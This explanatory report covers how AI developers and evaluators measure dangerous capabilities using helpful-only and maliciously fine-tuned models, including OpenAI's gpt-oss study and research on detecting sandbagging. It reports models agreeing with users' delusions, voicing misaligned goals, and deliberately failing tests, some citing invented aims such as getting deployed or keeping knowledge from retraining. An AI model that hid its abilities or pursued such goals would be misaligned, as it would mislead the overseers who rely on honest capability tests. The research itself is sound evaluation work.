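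The helpful-only study trained its own models from Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models because it was unclear how most of the existing ones had been made. The training rewarded compliance with harmful requests and included maths problems to preserve general ability. The new models showed much the same faults, and misalignment generally grew as training went on. Models trained on an equal amount of harmless data instead of the compliance data rarely complied with harmful requests and showed no egregious misalignment. The faults therefore come mainly from what anti-refusal training teaches, not from fine-tuning as such.

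### Which faults change a capability score

Much of this is alarming but has little to do with capability. A model that says it wants to rule the world can still answer a virology question correctly. Misalignment matters to whoever handles the model, and it makes a helpful-only version a poor guide to the released one's behavior, but it need not change its capability score. A loss of warmth need not change the score either. Ordinary models nearly always expressed sympathy when a user mentioned a bereavement or a breakup before asking about something else, while many helpful-only ones just answered the question. The researchers also looked inside their Qwen models for hidden distress. Signals associated with guilt and desperation were stronger when a model answered harmful requests, though generally still weaker than positive ones such as calm.

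Leftover refusals lower the score, and even a few can matter near a capability threshold. Sandbagging is harder to spot, because a deliberate wrong answer looks like any other wrong answer. In the arithmetic test, the system prompt assigned the model a goal, and other information suggested that a high score would interfere with it. The ordinary Opus 4.5 often recognized the setup as a test and rejected the premise. The helpful-only version wrote in its reasoning that the assigned goal mattered more than accuracy. This looks more like excessive obedience than scheming, and the other four helpful-only models sandbagged about as much as their ordinary counterparts or less. A typical virology test doesn't give the model a reason to fail, so the result doesn't prove that helpful-only Opus 4.5 would underperform on one. But evaluators can't assume that a model which rarely refuses is always trying.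 Reading its reasoning or training it on the task may help.

Agreement with delusions could matter when people work with the model, as in red teaming, where experts try to misuse a model to find out how much it helps. Anthropic gave its red teamers a helpful-only snapshot of Mythos 5.1. They found that it produced optimistic plans, reassured them about real obstacles, and backed down when challenged. Some of its dose and yield figures turned out to be guesses. People who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these errors. Anthropic adds that other versions also have these faults, but that they may be more pronounced in the helpful-only version it used.

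The biology experts rated this snapshot's helpfulness at a median of 2 out of 4, and those who had tried both models rated it equal to or below Mythos 5. If helpful-only training made the model more agreeable and less critical, that score could understate how much the released model would help an expert. The comparison with Mythos 5 is probably more reliable, because Anthropic used a helpful-only version of that model too.

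The questions about China show another way a model can stop refusing without becoming more informative. With reasoning switched on, the ordinary Qwen3.5 refused about 21% of the sensitive questions and gave a pro-government answer to 72.5%. The edited version refused none of them, but 96.5% of its answers followed the government line. Removing the refusals mostly uncovered more slanted answers. If something similar happened with a question about pathogens, a grader would see a fluent wrong answer and conclude that the model didn't know the right one.

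### What better training fixed

The researchers then wrote a description of a coherent character that helps with everything, and trained models to match that character. One version learned from conversations about the character, and another also learned from invented documents describing it.

Compared with the models given plain anti-refusal training, both versions were less misaligned, expressed less regret, and were better at obeying a system prompt that told them to refuse. The Qwen versions also censored less. All of them still complied with most harmful requests without an instruction to refuse. To check whether the misalignment was only hidden, the researchers asked about power-seeking straight after a harmful exchange. They found a small increase in misalignment in the document-trained models, but no trigger that reliably brought it out.

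The document-trained models still endorsed delusions, and their sandbagging was worse. They failed arithmetic on purpose significantly more often than either the ordinary models or the other helpful-only ones, sometimes even without an assigned goal. In those cases, their reasoning cited a goal they had invented, such as getting deployed or keeping knowledge that training would otherwise remove.

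The training that produced the most coherent character also produced the model least suited to a capability test. This is awkward because capability testing is one of the main reasons to have helpful-only models. A developer might reasonably keep two models, a coherent one for sensitive research and a cruder one, which expresses more regrets and fewer goals, for testing capabilities.

### Whether removing refusals damages ability

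The same weights store a model's knowledge and its refusals, so removing the refusals can also damage the knowledge. The safeguard-free model would then score too low, and a developer might place the model below a threshold that the released version has crossed.

The results of Hadetskyi and colleagues are fairly reassuring about general knowledge. But a model can retain its knowledge and still give worse answers. A researcher commenting on the helpful-only study reported that editing out a model's refusals made it more likely to repeat popular falsehoods, even though internal measurements suggested that it still encoded the correct information.

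A similar dispute concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply without changing its weights. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) found widespread evidence that jailbreaks make a model's answers less useful. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) found that this loss is smaller in more capable models, though it tends to persist on reasoning-heavy tasks and looked substantial in a preliminary test of agents.

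The safeguard-free model can also score too high. If the examples used in anti-refusal training contain good answers to dangerous questions, the model may learn information from them that the released version lacks.

### How Anthropic uses several snapshots

Anthropic tests several snapshots of a model during training and bases its decision on the version it plans to release and the trend leading up to it. Outside evaluators may get a version with harmlessness training, one without it, or both.

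For Mythos 5.1, the choice of version depended on whether refusals affected the results. Refusals tended to lower scores in red teaming, in trials of how much the model helps people, and in automated tests about known biological weapons, so several of the results come from the earlier helpful-only snapshot. Automated tests relevant to novel weapons used the final version. These involved designing RNA sequences and predicting how well a virus shell would package its cargo, which don't sound like tasks a model would refuse.

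The helpful-only snapshot still refused or underperformed on what Anthropic calls "a small fraction" of harmful or dual-use biology tasks, though the company believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions. That is easy to accept for known weapons, because the model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks where Anthropic considers anything above 0.80 notable, and the company was already treating it as able to help people with basic training make such weapons. Underestimating the model would matter more for the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 does not reach that threshold, partly because red teamers found its judgement weak and its ideas unoriginal. They were testing an earlier, helpful-only version, and Anthropic thinks some of these faults may be worse in that version.

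It isn't always clear which version produced which result. In its summary of the risk findings, Anthropic writes that all the evaluations "were run on the final snapshot", which is hard to reconcile with the detailed account a few pages later. Anthropic also writes in one place that Mythos 5.1 "has no safeguards" and in another that the model's safeguards are "more permissive".

Anthropic published a newer card with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful differences between the new card's opening section and those of previous cards. Anthropic introduces its snapshots and its arrangements for outside testing in the opening section of the September card.

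### One model under two names

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos through verification programmes.

A security firm or other vetted outsider with access to both Fable and Mythos could run the same tasks on each and attribute any consistent gap to the safeguards, because nothing else differs between the models. Testers of closed models seldom have such a comparison. The previous pair, which had identical weights, provides a precedent. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. Anthropic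 attributed the gap to cyber safeguards triggering on tasks that involved no hacking.

Mythos is not a helpful-only model, however. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models, and the company made a separate helpful-only variant of it. Zhang and colleagues found that verified access to Opus 5 didn't guarantee compliance either. A vetted tester can therefore measure what the relaxed filters were blocking, but not capabilities hidden by the model's trained refusals. The programmes are meant for beneficial work, so anyone testing how much the model can help with weapons would probably need a separate agreement with Anthropic.

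Anyone testing Fable 5 also needs to know which model is answering. When Fable 5 came back after an export ban in July, users complained that it had got worse. According to paddo, an outside benchmarking firm worked out that the weights were unchanged and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8. Any score from that setup partly measures Opus 4.8.

### How to check a stand-in

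An evaluator can check with fairly little effort whether a stand-in is close enough, starting with how often it still refuses. This must be measured on the dangerous-capability test itself, since a model may comply on one subject and refuse on another, as Kimi K2 did after Hadetskyi and colleagues had weakened its refusals.

The stand-in and the released model should also score about the same on harmless benchmarks. How close is close enough depends on the number of questions. If both versions have accuracy p on n independently sampled questions each, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

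√(2p(1 − p) / n)

If both versions score about 70% on 500 questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is 2.9 percentage points, so a gap of up to about 5.7 points could easily be chance. With 5,000 questions, that limit drops to about 1.8 points. Comparing the two versions' answers to the same questions one by one usually lowers it further.

The harmless benchmarks should include long reasoning and agent tasks, because a general knowledge quiz could miss the damage that matters. Evaluators should run them on the released model with its outer filters off, or a gap like the one on Terminal-Bench would look like a difference in skill. Even identical scores would not rule out sandbagging, since a model might underperform only on the dangerous questions.

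Ideally, the stand-in comes from the same snapshot as the released model, but outsiders who test before release often can't get that snapshot. METR (2026) evaluated an early snapshot of Mythos 5.2 and recorded its observations on September 23, nearly seven weeks before the launch. On tasks with checkable answers, it judged the snapshot a substantial step above Fable 5.1, which had been out for only three weeks. When models change that fast, an evaluator who has to use an older helpful-only snapshot should also compare the ordinary version of that snapshot with the final model, to see how much the later training added.

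Both versions also need the same tools, time and test software. Anthropic recently updated its software for a multiple-choice virology test so that newer models could use their thinking settings. Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the old software, but Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59 on the new software. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful, but a careless evaluator could attribute a gap of that size to the removal of refusals. Tools can also interfere with human trials. Mowshowitz quotes a passage from the card about a biology exercise with Mythos 5.2, in which teams reported significant operational problems that had more to do with the product and its tools than with what the model could do.

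## What did task-specific fine-tuning add when OpenAI tried it on its own model?

OpenAI released two open-weight models, called gpt-oss, on August 5, 2025. Once people had the weights, the company could not patch the models or withdraw access. Before the release, it therefore used malicious fine-tuning to make the larger model, gpt-oss-120b (gpt-oss from here on), as dangerous as possible in biology and in cybersecurity, and tested the results. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment.

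The training raised some biology scores a great deal, mostly because the model stopped refusing and could browse the web, but it hardly changed the cybersecurity scores. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss stayed below the High threshold in both areas. Wallace and colleagues left out AI self-improvement, the third area OpenAI tracks, because they judged the model far from High there and doubted that a little more training would change that.

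### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

The worst case depends on the attacker's skills and resources. Wallace and colleagues assume an attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker can't build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but can do a lot of further training on an existing one.

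That is a generous budget. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the original training run took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, which would cost $4.2 million at an assumed $2 an hour. An attacker near the top of the range could spend more than that on retraining, so this attacker differs from OpenAI mainly in know-how and data. OpenAI also had resources that few real attackers would have, including its own reinforcement learning software and in-house biology data. Assembling some of that data takes more expertise than a novice has, so the estimate is probably too high for novices.

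The assumption does not cover all actors. METR (2025), which reviewed the method before the release, gives the example of a biotech start-up that extensively retrains the model for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights. A malicious user could start from those weights without paying for the retraining. OpenAI did not ask METR to consider that case.

OpenAI first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe prompts, which brought its refusal rate on them close to zero without lowering its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. It then used reinforcement learning to train one version on biology tasks and another on cybersecurity tasks. Both versions could use a web browser during training, and the cybersecurity version could also use a computer terminal. Wallace and colleagues published only a high-level description of the training and kept the weights private.

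OpenAI compared the results with those of its closed model o3, which it had judged to be below High in both biology and cybersecurity, and of three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. For biology, it used a helpful-only o3 to approximate what someone could get from the closed model through jailbreaks or by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces. For cybersecurity, it used the ordinary o3 because that model refused only 0.7% of the time.

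### Four biology tests and their expert baselines

All four in-house tests have human expert scores for comparison, but those scores don't all measure the same thing.

| Test | What the model has to do | Expert baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about the five stages of creating a biological threat, from the idea to the release | About 20% |
| Biorisk Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions about things people learn from colleagues or by trying them | 80% for the experts' most common answers; 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile |
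| ProtocolQA | Explain how to fix a published laboratory protocol that contains a planted error | 54%; the median expert scored 42% |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find the error in a protocol that a scientist has used personally and that is not online | 36.4% for an expert at the 80th percentile |

An expert at the 80th percentile did better than about four in five of the others. (OpenAI's model card calls the 54% on ProtocolQA a consensus of experts, while the paper calls it the 80th percentile.)

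The released gpt-oss scored zero on Gryphon Free Response because it refused to answer. After the training, it easily passed the expert baseline. This was the only one of the four tests with many refusals, since the other three cover harmless work that needs similar skills. The baseline was also easy to pass, as all three Chinese models did so after Wallace and colleagues used jailbreaks and repeated attempts to get answers out of them. The result shows that gpt-oss can write competently about these subjects, but gives little evidence of whether the model is more dangerous than its rivals.

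Finding errors in protocols proved much harder. Early experiments had shown that models were furthest behind experts at this skill, so OpenAI added training data made up of real protocols into which o3 had inserted errors. The fine-tuned model still fell short of the experts on both ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench. On the tacit knowledge test, it did better than the expert at the 80th percentile but worse than the experts' consensus, so whether it "matched experts" depends on the baseline.

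### Refusals, browsing and domain training

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to ending refusals and to the browser. Their charts show each step separately, but the text gives few of the values. Paper Notes' *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a machine-written summary, lists figures for the bars. These need some caution. For example, o3 is slightly ahead of the fine-tuned model on tacit knowledge in the summary, as it is in OpenAI's model card, but one point behind in the paper. The general pattern in the summary's figures still fits what Wallace and colleagues write.

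| Version | Gryphon Free Response | Tacit Knowledge | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss as released | 0.0 | 68.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| Without refusals | 62.5 | 67.0 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| Without refusals, with browsing | 66.9 | 75.4 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| The same, with extra biology training | 71.5 | 75.7 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| o3 without refusals, with browsing | 72.0 | 76.9 | 39.2 | 32.2 |

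The extra biology training added 0.3 to 4.6 points, depending on the test. On Gryphon Free Response, ending refusals accounted for 62.5 of the 71.5 points gained. On the tacit knowledge test, where the model had not been refusing, browsing added 8.4 points and the other changes roughly cancelled each other out.

ProtocolQA has 108 questions, so with scores of around 25%, the standard error of the difference between two versions is about 6 points or a little less. The 4 points the model seems to lose when it stops refusing and the 2.6 points it gains from biology training could both easily be due to chance. The 11-point gap to o3 is less likely to be due to chance.

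An evaluator who only removed the refusals and turned on a browser would therefore have come within 5 points of the full result on every test. However, OpenAI also trained the model to search better, and the figures don't separate the effect of that training from the effect of having a browser. OpenAI blocked some websites, including a large collection of published protocols, to stop the model from looking up the answers.

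Wallace and colleagues also gave the model more computing power during the test by having it answer each multiple-choice question many times and taking the most common answer. This did not raise the score, but it was worth trying because a malicious user could do it without any training.

Wallace and colleagues looked at whether an attacker could gain by restoring knowledge that OpenAI had held back. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's original training data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. When they removed the refusals from o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained on those datasets in full, it did about as well on biology as gpt-oss. They take this as a sign that an attacker might not easily improve gpt-oss by training it on more biology text. That seems fair for the data that OpenAI halved, but the comparison is weaker evidence about the documents it removed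 altogether, and the paper lists as a limitation that restoring those might help.

### SecureBio's outside tests

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, ran four more automated tests with OpenAI. One covers the knowledge needed to work with certain human pathogens, another common methods in molecular biology, and a third troubleshooting virology experiments. The last has 70 open questions that only a handful of specialists could answer well.

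On average, the fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing. The comparison with R1 is only approximate because Wallace and colleagues tested Perplexity's Deep Research product, which they believed was built on R1.

According to the values in Paper Notes, the fine-tuned model scored 3.0, 4.5 and 4.8 points higher than the Perplexity product on three of the tests but 8.4 points lower on virology troubleshooting, where it scored 36.4%. OpenAI had left out the virology questions that needed images, leaving only 101, so the gap could be due to chance. The lower score still matters because virology is close to what people worry about most. The extra biology training also had no visible benefit on SecureBio's tests, where the model scored slightly lower afterwards on three of the four. The small gains on OpenAI's own tests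 may therefore reflect practice on similar questions more than a general improvement in biology.

SecureBio's assessment went beyond these tests to longer design tasks, tasks for agents, and attempts by people to misuse the model. SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally beat an ordinary DeepSeek R1 but remained below o3 in reliability and depth. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out too late for SecureBio to include. OpenAI itself compared them with the fine-tuned gpt-oss and found them competitive, so this part of the case for releasing gpt-oss depends on the company's own tests.

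### Cybersecurity: much training and little gain

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden string of text, the flag. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on 264 such challenges, some at high-school or college level and some with no set level, and kept the professional ones for the final test. It ran each challenge 16 times and reported the chance of at least one success in 12 attempts. A model can score well on this measure even if it usually fails. If it has an independent 10% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt, it has a 72% chance (1 − 0.9¹²) of solving it at least once in 12 attempts.

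Even so, the training raised the score on professional challenges only slightly, and the gain was within the margin of error. The fine-tuned model finished 3 points behind o3. (Wallace and colleagues call their margins 95% confidence intervals, but they describe taking the 5th and 95th percentiles, which would make them 90% intervals. Wider intervals would only make the gain less certain.)

OpenAI also used five simulated networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty, in which an attacker has to chain several steps. No model solved any of them without hints. The paper implies that models had some success with hints, but according to the model card, no model solved any scenario even with hints. Wallace and colleagues had no human baseline for these tests but expected a security professional to solve all five networks and most of the challenges.

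OpenAI also tried to raise the scores by training gpt-oss to imitate a stronger internal model's successful solutions, and by having gpt-oss propose several possible next steps and pick the best. Neither method added more than four points or brought gpt-oss up to o3's level.

A patient attacker could simply keep trying. To estimate how far that would go, they fitted a curve to the results, in which p is the chance of success on a single attempt, k is the number of attempts, and α describes how much each further attempt helps:

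chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

α is 1 when attempts are independent and lower when a model tends to repeat the same mistake, in which case extra attempts help less. By this estimate, gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75% on the professional challenges. Someone searching downloaded code for flaws could make that many, because failed attempts use only computing time. On a live system, hundreds of failures would probably attract attention.

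Wallace and colleagues explain, fairly convincingly, that the two things that had helped most in biology, removing refusals and using a browser, helped little in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss never refused any of the tasks. Even after training with the browser, the model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%.

Most of the failures had little to do with hacking knowledge. The model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, ignored hints, gave up on promising approaches and sometimes just guessed the answer. OpenAI had already trained it extensively on general agent work before release, and a few hundred more challenges didn't fix those habits. A model with less of that general training might have gained more, so the small gain for gpt-oss doesn't show that cybersecurity fine-tuning is generally useless. (Whether such training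 reveals an ability or teaches a new one is a separate question.)

### METR's review

OpenAI asked three outside parties to comment on the method: METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang, who has co-written papers on AI agents that exploit software flaws. They saw an early draft of the paper, unpublished details of the training data, and results from a trial run on o4-mini. They also had an hour to ask OpenAI questions. The review took place before OpenAI ran the experiments on gpt-oss, so the reviewers could still influence them.

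According to METR, OpenAI limited recommendations to better elicitation or further tests that were relevant to catastrophic risk and that it could carry out within 14 working days using data it could obtain. That is enough time to rerun a benchmark or add some training data, but it would rule out most laboratory trials with people. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release it.

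METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several of them improved the study. METR asked for checks on ProtocolQA, and an earlier version of the test turned out to have overestimated performance, so OpenAI fixed the problem and retested every model. OpenAI used training data with planted errors because METR had asked for material closer to ProtocolQA. METR also asked OpenAI to distinguish failures caused by refusals from those caused by a lack of ability, so the charts show a version with only the refusals removed.

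METR writes that OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted, but METR's table adds up to eight: five of seven on elicitation, two of six on further tests, one of three requests for information, and none on safeguards, where there was only one. The nine may come from a different count. OpenAI reports in the model card that the three reviewers made 22 recommendations in total and that it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they marked as urgent. By either count, OpenAI accepted most of METR's advice about training the model but only a third of its suggestions for further tests.

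METR and OpenAI disagreed mainly about thresholds. METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for calling a model High, such as which expert baselines the model would have to exceed. OpenAI answered that it makes a holistic judgement that also considers threat models and safeguards. METR asked again when the paper came out, and OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" in biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them, or how it had registered them. METR counts this recommendation as only partly addressed and the other five urgent ones as implemented.

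Registering a threshold in advance stops a developer from changing it after seeing the score, but outsiders can't tell whether this worked if they never see the threshold. METR suggests that developers could update their thresholds regularly, as long as they share them with the public or outside reviewers before running the tests.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve its published review. METR says its conclusions didn't change, but it made one material edit. The original text had compared the published paper with the earlier draft on thresholds, the point on which METR was least satisfied. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because it considers drafts confidential.

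### How strong the case for release was

OpenAI had different evidence for each of its two claims: that gpt-oss was below High, and that it added little to what people could already do with other open models.

In biology, the first claim relies heavily on o3. The argument is that the fine-tuned gpt-oss was no more capable than o3, and that o3 was below the High threshold. The tests support the first part reasonably well, although the two models were close on several of them. The second part was OpenAI's own judgement, and by some measures o3 was close to the threshold. METR notes that o3 had beaten the expert baselines on three of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests, the exception being ProtocolQA.

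The assessment therefore relied heavily on ProtocolQA. OpenAI was advised to drop it from the thresholds because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly, but kept it, arguing that it gave a signal that the other tests didn't. TroubleshootingBench, new in this study, gives some independent support, because o3 also fell short of its expert baseline. It's less clear that falling short on such tests makes a model safe. OpenAI defines High in terms of help for novices, and help can get a novice further than they would get alone even if it's worse than a leading expert's.

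The obvious weakness of the second claim is that the rival models got no malicious fine-tuning and did not have the same tools. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they are therefore underestimating what those models could do at worst. This favours their conclusion, because if an ordinary Kimi K2 or Qwen3 came close to a fine-tuned gpt-oss, similarly trained versions would probably have come closer or overtaken it. But the study didn't measure the rivals' worst case, so it can't show that the open models already available were safe.

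One exception was TroubleshootingBench, where both the released and the fine-tuned gpt-oss did significantly better than all three rivals. Wallace and colleagues therefore claim only that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier.

Comparing new models with existing ones can also be misleading when developers do it repeatedly. Suppose five open models come out in a row, each scoring 3 points higher than the last. Every developer can truthfully say that its release adds little, but the fifth model scores 12 points above the first and may be over the threshold. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and argue that developers should also consider the absolute level of risk.

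OpenAI lists several reasons why the true worst case could be worse than the one it found. Its training sets were small and patchy, with many cryptography challenges but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Its tools were basic, and other researchers have had better results by splitting the work between several cooperating agents. A dedicated team with more time might have got more out of the model. But most of the tests were harmless stand-ins, which can overstate the danger.

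All this makes the study stronger evidence than a refusal rate, which developers of other open models had usually used to estimate the danger, but it doesn't establish an upper limit on that danger. The first version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* says the results contributed to the decision to release the model. The abstract of the ICLR 2026 version instead says the results led the researchers to believe that the new harm from the release would be limited.

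### How the result has aged

Being weaker than o3 is much less reassuring in late 2026 than it was in August 2025. OpenAI had started treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology a few weeks before it released gpt-oss. In April 2026, SecureBio tested two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biological content filter switched off. Both versions exceeded all the expert human scores on SecureBio's tests of biological knowledge. They also did well on its agent tasks, though SecureBio found those results less conclusive.

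Models' cybersecurity abilities have changed even more. None of the models in the gpt-oss study could get through a simulated network without hints. By July 2026, the open-weight Kimi K3 had completed a long simulated attack once in the joint British and American assessment. The networks differed, so the results aren't directly comparable, but longer attacks require the general abilities that gpt-oss lacked, such as managing its time and persisting with a plan. OpenAI's explanation for the small gain from training may not hold for a model that has those abilities.

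Wallace and colleagues had expected open models to catch up, and wrote that even small ones might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace. They said safe releases would then need new approaches, such as weights that resist training for certain tasks and better defences across society.

The estimate for gpt-oss itself may also be out of date, even though the model's weights haven't changed. Attackers now have better software for running agents and stronger models to generate training examples. They could probably get more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did in 2025, though most would start with a newer open model. The finding that gpt-oss added little to the danger has therefore held up better than any estimate of how dangerous someone could make it.

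OpenAI has since applied the result to gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models for classifying content. When it released them, it reasoned that the earlier worst-case testing still applied because they were fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss and their training had included no additional biology or cybersecurity data. This is sensible for models closely derived from a tested one, but a new model with stronger general abilities would need its own malicious fine-tuning test.

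## Does fine-tuning reveal an ability or teach a new one?

OpenAI measured how much gpt-oss's scores rose with further training, but a score can rise for two reasons. The training may reveal an ability the model already had, which would mean the developer's test missed it. Or the training may teach the model a new ability, in which case the test may have been accurate for the model before that training.

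The answer also affects who could misuse the model. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, explain that people with few resources may be able to bring out an ability that a model already has, because this can take very little data and computing power. Teaching a new ability takes more information, and the amount is easier to predict. Before fine-tuning, a model that has the ability but doesn't show it can get the same score as a model that lacks it.

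The training method alone doesn't show whether fine-tuning revealed an ability or taught a new one. According to *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026), supervised fine-tuning on good enough examples can teach a model behaviour it would never have produced by itself. Reinforcement learning may only make existing behaviour more frequent, especially if the training keeps the model close to where it started.

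### Password-locked models

Researchers don't know how much ability an ordinary model is hiding, so they can't check whether a method has found all of it. They get around this by building models that hide a known amount. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained a capable model to give a strong model's answer when the prompt contained a password and to copy a much weaker model's answer when it didn't. The finished model performs well only with the password.

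An evaluator who doesn't know the password then tries to restore the performance, and the experimenters use the password to see how close the evaluator got:

share recovered = (score after training − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

If a password-locked model scores 20% without the password, 70% with it, and 60% without it after training, the training has recovered 80% of the hidden performance.

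The password works as a yardstick because it contains no information about the task. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, meaning a prompt that doesn't supply the ability itself. A reasonable prompt could ask a model to translate French words as a professional would, but it couldn't include a French dictionary.

They tested models of about 7 billion parameters, which were small even in 2024. On tasks with long written answers, such as programming, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, probably because a one-letter answer gives the model much less information to learn from than a page of code. Training on one subject usually restored performance on others, even when each subject had its own password.

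Demonstrations from a weaker model worked less well. The locked model outperformed the weaker one but often stayed far below its own best performance, however many examples it saw. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens Anthropic's early tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from a previous version of Claude.

Reinforcement learning often worked, provided the locked model got some answers right to begin with. In mathematics, the locked model had learned to copy a very weak model, so it produced too few good solutions to learn much from.

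### An auditing game

Evaluators in these experiments knew that the model was hiding something. In December 2025, researchers at UK AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic made the task more realistic by turning it into a game (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three that were benign. A blue team of similar size had to tell them apart. It had 160 person-hours when it could not train the models, then another 80 with training allowed.

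Both sandbaggers were versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, trained to imitate the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Cedar did so on many tasks, while Oak did so only on hacking challenges that involved tools. The red team gave two of the benign models odd habits, such as switching languages or using too many double negatives, to make them look suspicious. The third benign model, Yew, was Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that only made it look bigger. The blue team also had an ordinary copy of Llama 3.1 8B that it knew was not sandbagging.

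Without training, the blue team classified only one model of the five correctly. It suspected all three benign models and said that Cedar was the only one fit to deploy. Cedar's errors looked natural because it had learned them from a model that really was weaker. (Helpful-only Opus 4.5, by contrast, wrote down its reasons for failing an arithmetic test.)

The blue team got two of the five right with training. For each task, it trained the suspect model repeatedly on a single transcript of a stronger Claude model solving a problem correctly. This raised Cedar above its password score, and the blue team caught it. The team ran out of time before it could try this on Oak's hacking challenges, but a check after the game showed that the training would have worked.

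| Training | Cedar, which hid many abilities | Oak, which hid only hacking | Llama 3.1 8B, which hid nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One demonstration of the tested task | Rose above its password score | Gained about 35 points on hacking | Gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks |
| One demonstration of another task | Gained 17 points on hacking after a science example | Gained nothing on hacking | Gained 10 points on the same reasoning tasks after a coding example |

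Anti-refusal training almost eliminated refusals, but it restored none of the models' hidden performance, and scores on most tasks fell. Earlier studies had used this kind of training to get sandbagging models to show their abilities, though often with training data much closer to the test. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* notes that prompting a helpful-only model is convenient because a developer can use the same model to test many abilities. In this game, though, training a model only to stop refusing would not have revealed what it could do.

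Improvement alone doesn't prove that a model was hiding an ability, because benign models can improve too. One of them, Baobab, gained 10 points on hard science questions after a single demonstration, so the blue team kept suspecting it. Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. Training every model on the task and using the higher score may be enough for a developer that only wants to know how capable its model is, but it doesn't show why the first score was low.

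Oak's result is also hard to interpret. The password raised its hacking score by only 13 points, while training on one demonstration raised it by about 35. The extra 22 points may have come from better use of the tools, or from ability that the password didn't unlock. Some of the gain may also be luck, because the blue team kept the version of each model that scored highest on the test itself. So even in a model built to hide an ability, training can raise the score by much more than the amount hidden.

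### Other methods compared with fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on demonstrations can always teach an ability as well as reveal one, because the demonstrations contain correct answers. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) avoid this problem with a newer method, described in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*. They recorded a model's internal activity when it answered honestly and when it underperformed. Then, while the model ran, they set the part that differed to its value from the honest answers. This leaves the weights unchanged and adds no information about any particular question, so if the model starts answering correctly, it must have had the knowledge already.

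On eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, grafting recovered between 94% and 101% of the hidden performance on average. Fine-tuning recovered between 90% and 103%, and adding random noise to the weights, a method other researchers had proposed, recovered almost nothing. Le and colleagues varied the number of pairs of honest and dishonest examples used for grafting in two models, and two to five pairs were enough. An adjustment they derived from school science questions also uncovered hidden answers on WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge.

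These results partly overturn those of *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025), which found that fine-tuning worked but changing internal activity didn't. Le and colleagues attribute the difference partly to setting the activity to a measured value instead of just pushing it in the right direction.

However, grafting requires examples of the model answering honestly, which an evaluator may not have if the model is really sandbagging. When Le and colleagues tried to get such examples without the password, recovery on dangerous knowledge fell to about 28%. Grafting also requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders have only for open-weight models.

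Both methods failed on circuit-breaking, a tougher lock that disrupts the model's internal activity whenever the password is missing. Grafting made these models slightly worse, and fine-tuning recovered no more than 19% of the hidden performance. The models still had the ability, since the password restored their performance.

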